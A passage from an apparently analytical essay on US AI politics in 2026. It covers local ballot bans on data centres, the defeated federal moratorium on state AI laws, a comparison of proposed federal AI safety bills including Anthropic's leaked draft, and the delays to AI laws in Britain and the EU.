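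About half of the contests were in Ohio. Several towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, enough power for many thousands of homes (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). People complained about electricity prices, water, noise and land use. Developers could offer construction jobs and property taxes, but a finished data centre employs few people. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless". When he explained that services such as Netflix depend on them, some answered that Netflix was already working fine.

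A data centre distributes gains and losses very differently from a law against extinction. The company's gain is large and concentrated, but so is the neighbours' loss, and the neighbours know they are the ones affected. Suppose a homeowner expects a nearby site to take $10,000 off the value of the house, and an evening spent knocking on doors raises the chance of a ban by one in 500. That evening is worth $20 to the homeowner. By the same selfish calculation, a letter to Congress about extinction was worth a tenth of a cent. These figures are invented, but the gap is so wide that more accurate ones would hardly close it. Neighbours also notice who turns up to meetings, and in some places they already had experience of organising. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to years of work by Black environmental organisers.

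Voting on data centres directly helped just as much. A voter who ranks data centres nineteenth among their worries will choose a congressional candidate based on the first few, but that lower-ranked worry can decide their vote on a ballot measure about data centres alone. People can also vote on a measure without having to choose between parties. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area while voting overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, and the law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between the parties in places that passed restrictions.

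This suggests that widespread but shallow concern can beat a rich industry when voters decide directly. It is harder to say whether concern about extinction could do the same, because all 41 contests were about where companies may build rather than what they may train. Judging by the polls, a state-wide vote on safety tests for AI would probably start with a large majority in favour. But it would not have angry neighbours behind it, and the industry would have more reason to fight it than a ban in a small town.

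Local bans could still affect the pace of AI. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. If that happened, people worried about their electricity bills would have done more to slow AI development than two decades of warnings about extinction. But the bans could also just move the computers to another state or country.

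### From the election to Congress

Industry money had already failed in Congress before AI became a campaign issue. In the summer of 2025, technology companies wanted a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise and then withdrew her support less than a day later. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Very few voters were probably following this, but state governments and children's advocates opposed the plan, so organised groups can defeat the industry even when the public isn't paying attention.

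Passing a new law is harder than stopping one. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* was pessimistic about the chances of the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. By the morning after the election, Hashim expected Congress to pass a stronger law in the first months of 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

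By 4 December, three major proposals were circulating, along with a draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress until Politico published it in October. None had become law. The descriptions below are based on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) and, for Anthropic's draft, The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

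| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | The same, and require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval comes at release, after training |
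| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | The same three powers as the FRONTIER Act, plus government evaluators inside AI companies, liability when a model harms third parties in ways its developer didn't intend, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Set up outside evaluation of models and let the government ask a court to block one | Evaluators need no licence, and the government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |

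Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as weaker than the main bill before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic answered that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The other three proposals would leave stronger state laws alone, which conflicts directly with Leading the Future's main demand. Public First had asked for binding rules, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not set any.

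The proposals deal much more directly with catastrophe than the campaign did. Hardly any candidate promised to slow the growth of AI's capabilities, but a draft bill in Congress would let the government do so. Concern about extinction reached Congress mainly through its own members, some of whom became worried about AI in September. Voters gave Democrats their majorities because they were angry about prices and Trump, and the worried members can now use those majorities to act on an issue most voters were not thinking about.

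Those members still need help from the other party. Bills that have not passed by early January expire with the old Congress, so sponsors must introduce them again. With 56 senators, the highest number Hashim thought likely, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even on the most favourable count, they would be short by 11 votes in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, since the defeat was so heavy and AI companies have begun to soften their opposition. But Trump has spent two years promoting the industry, and he could also refuse if he decides he has little left to lose.

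### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no equivalent of Leading the Future. Its election law caps a party's national campaign spending at roughly £34 million (about $45 million), well below the $72.3 million that AI super PACs alone spent in the United States in 2026. British people also said they were worried about AI in polls in 2023 and 2025. If campaign money were the main obstacle, Britain should have acted sooner.

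It didn't. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, won the election of July 2024 and included the idea in its first legislative programme. Ministers then postponed the bill. According to press reports, they did so partly to stay close to the Trump administration and to avoid putting off investors. By July 2026 there was still no such law, although more than a hundred parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement.

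The European Union did pass a law, the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of those risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months, after industry and several governments complained about the burden on European companies. The proposal left the duties on the most capable models largely in place.

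Industry lobbied hard in both places, so the comparison doesn't rule out money as a cause. It does suggest that a law can be delayed without American-style election spending. British ministers could delay theirs because they expected to lose more by upsetting an investor or ally than by upsetting the public, and because AI ranked low among voters' worries, as it did in all five countries the Seismic Foundation surveyed in 2025.
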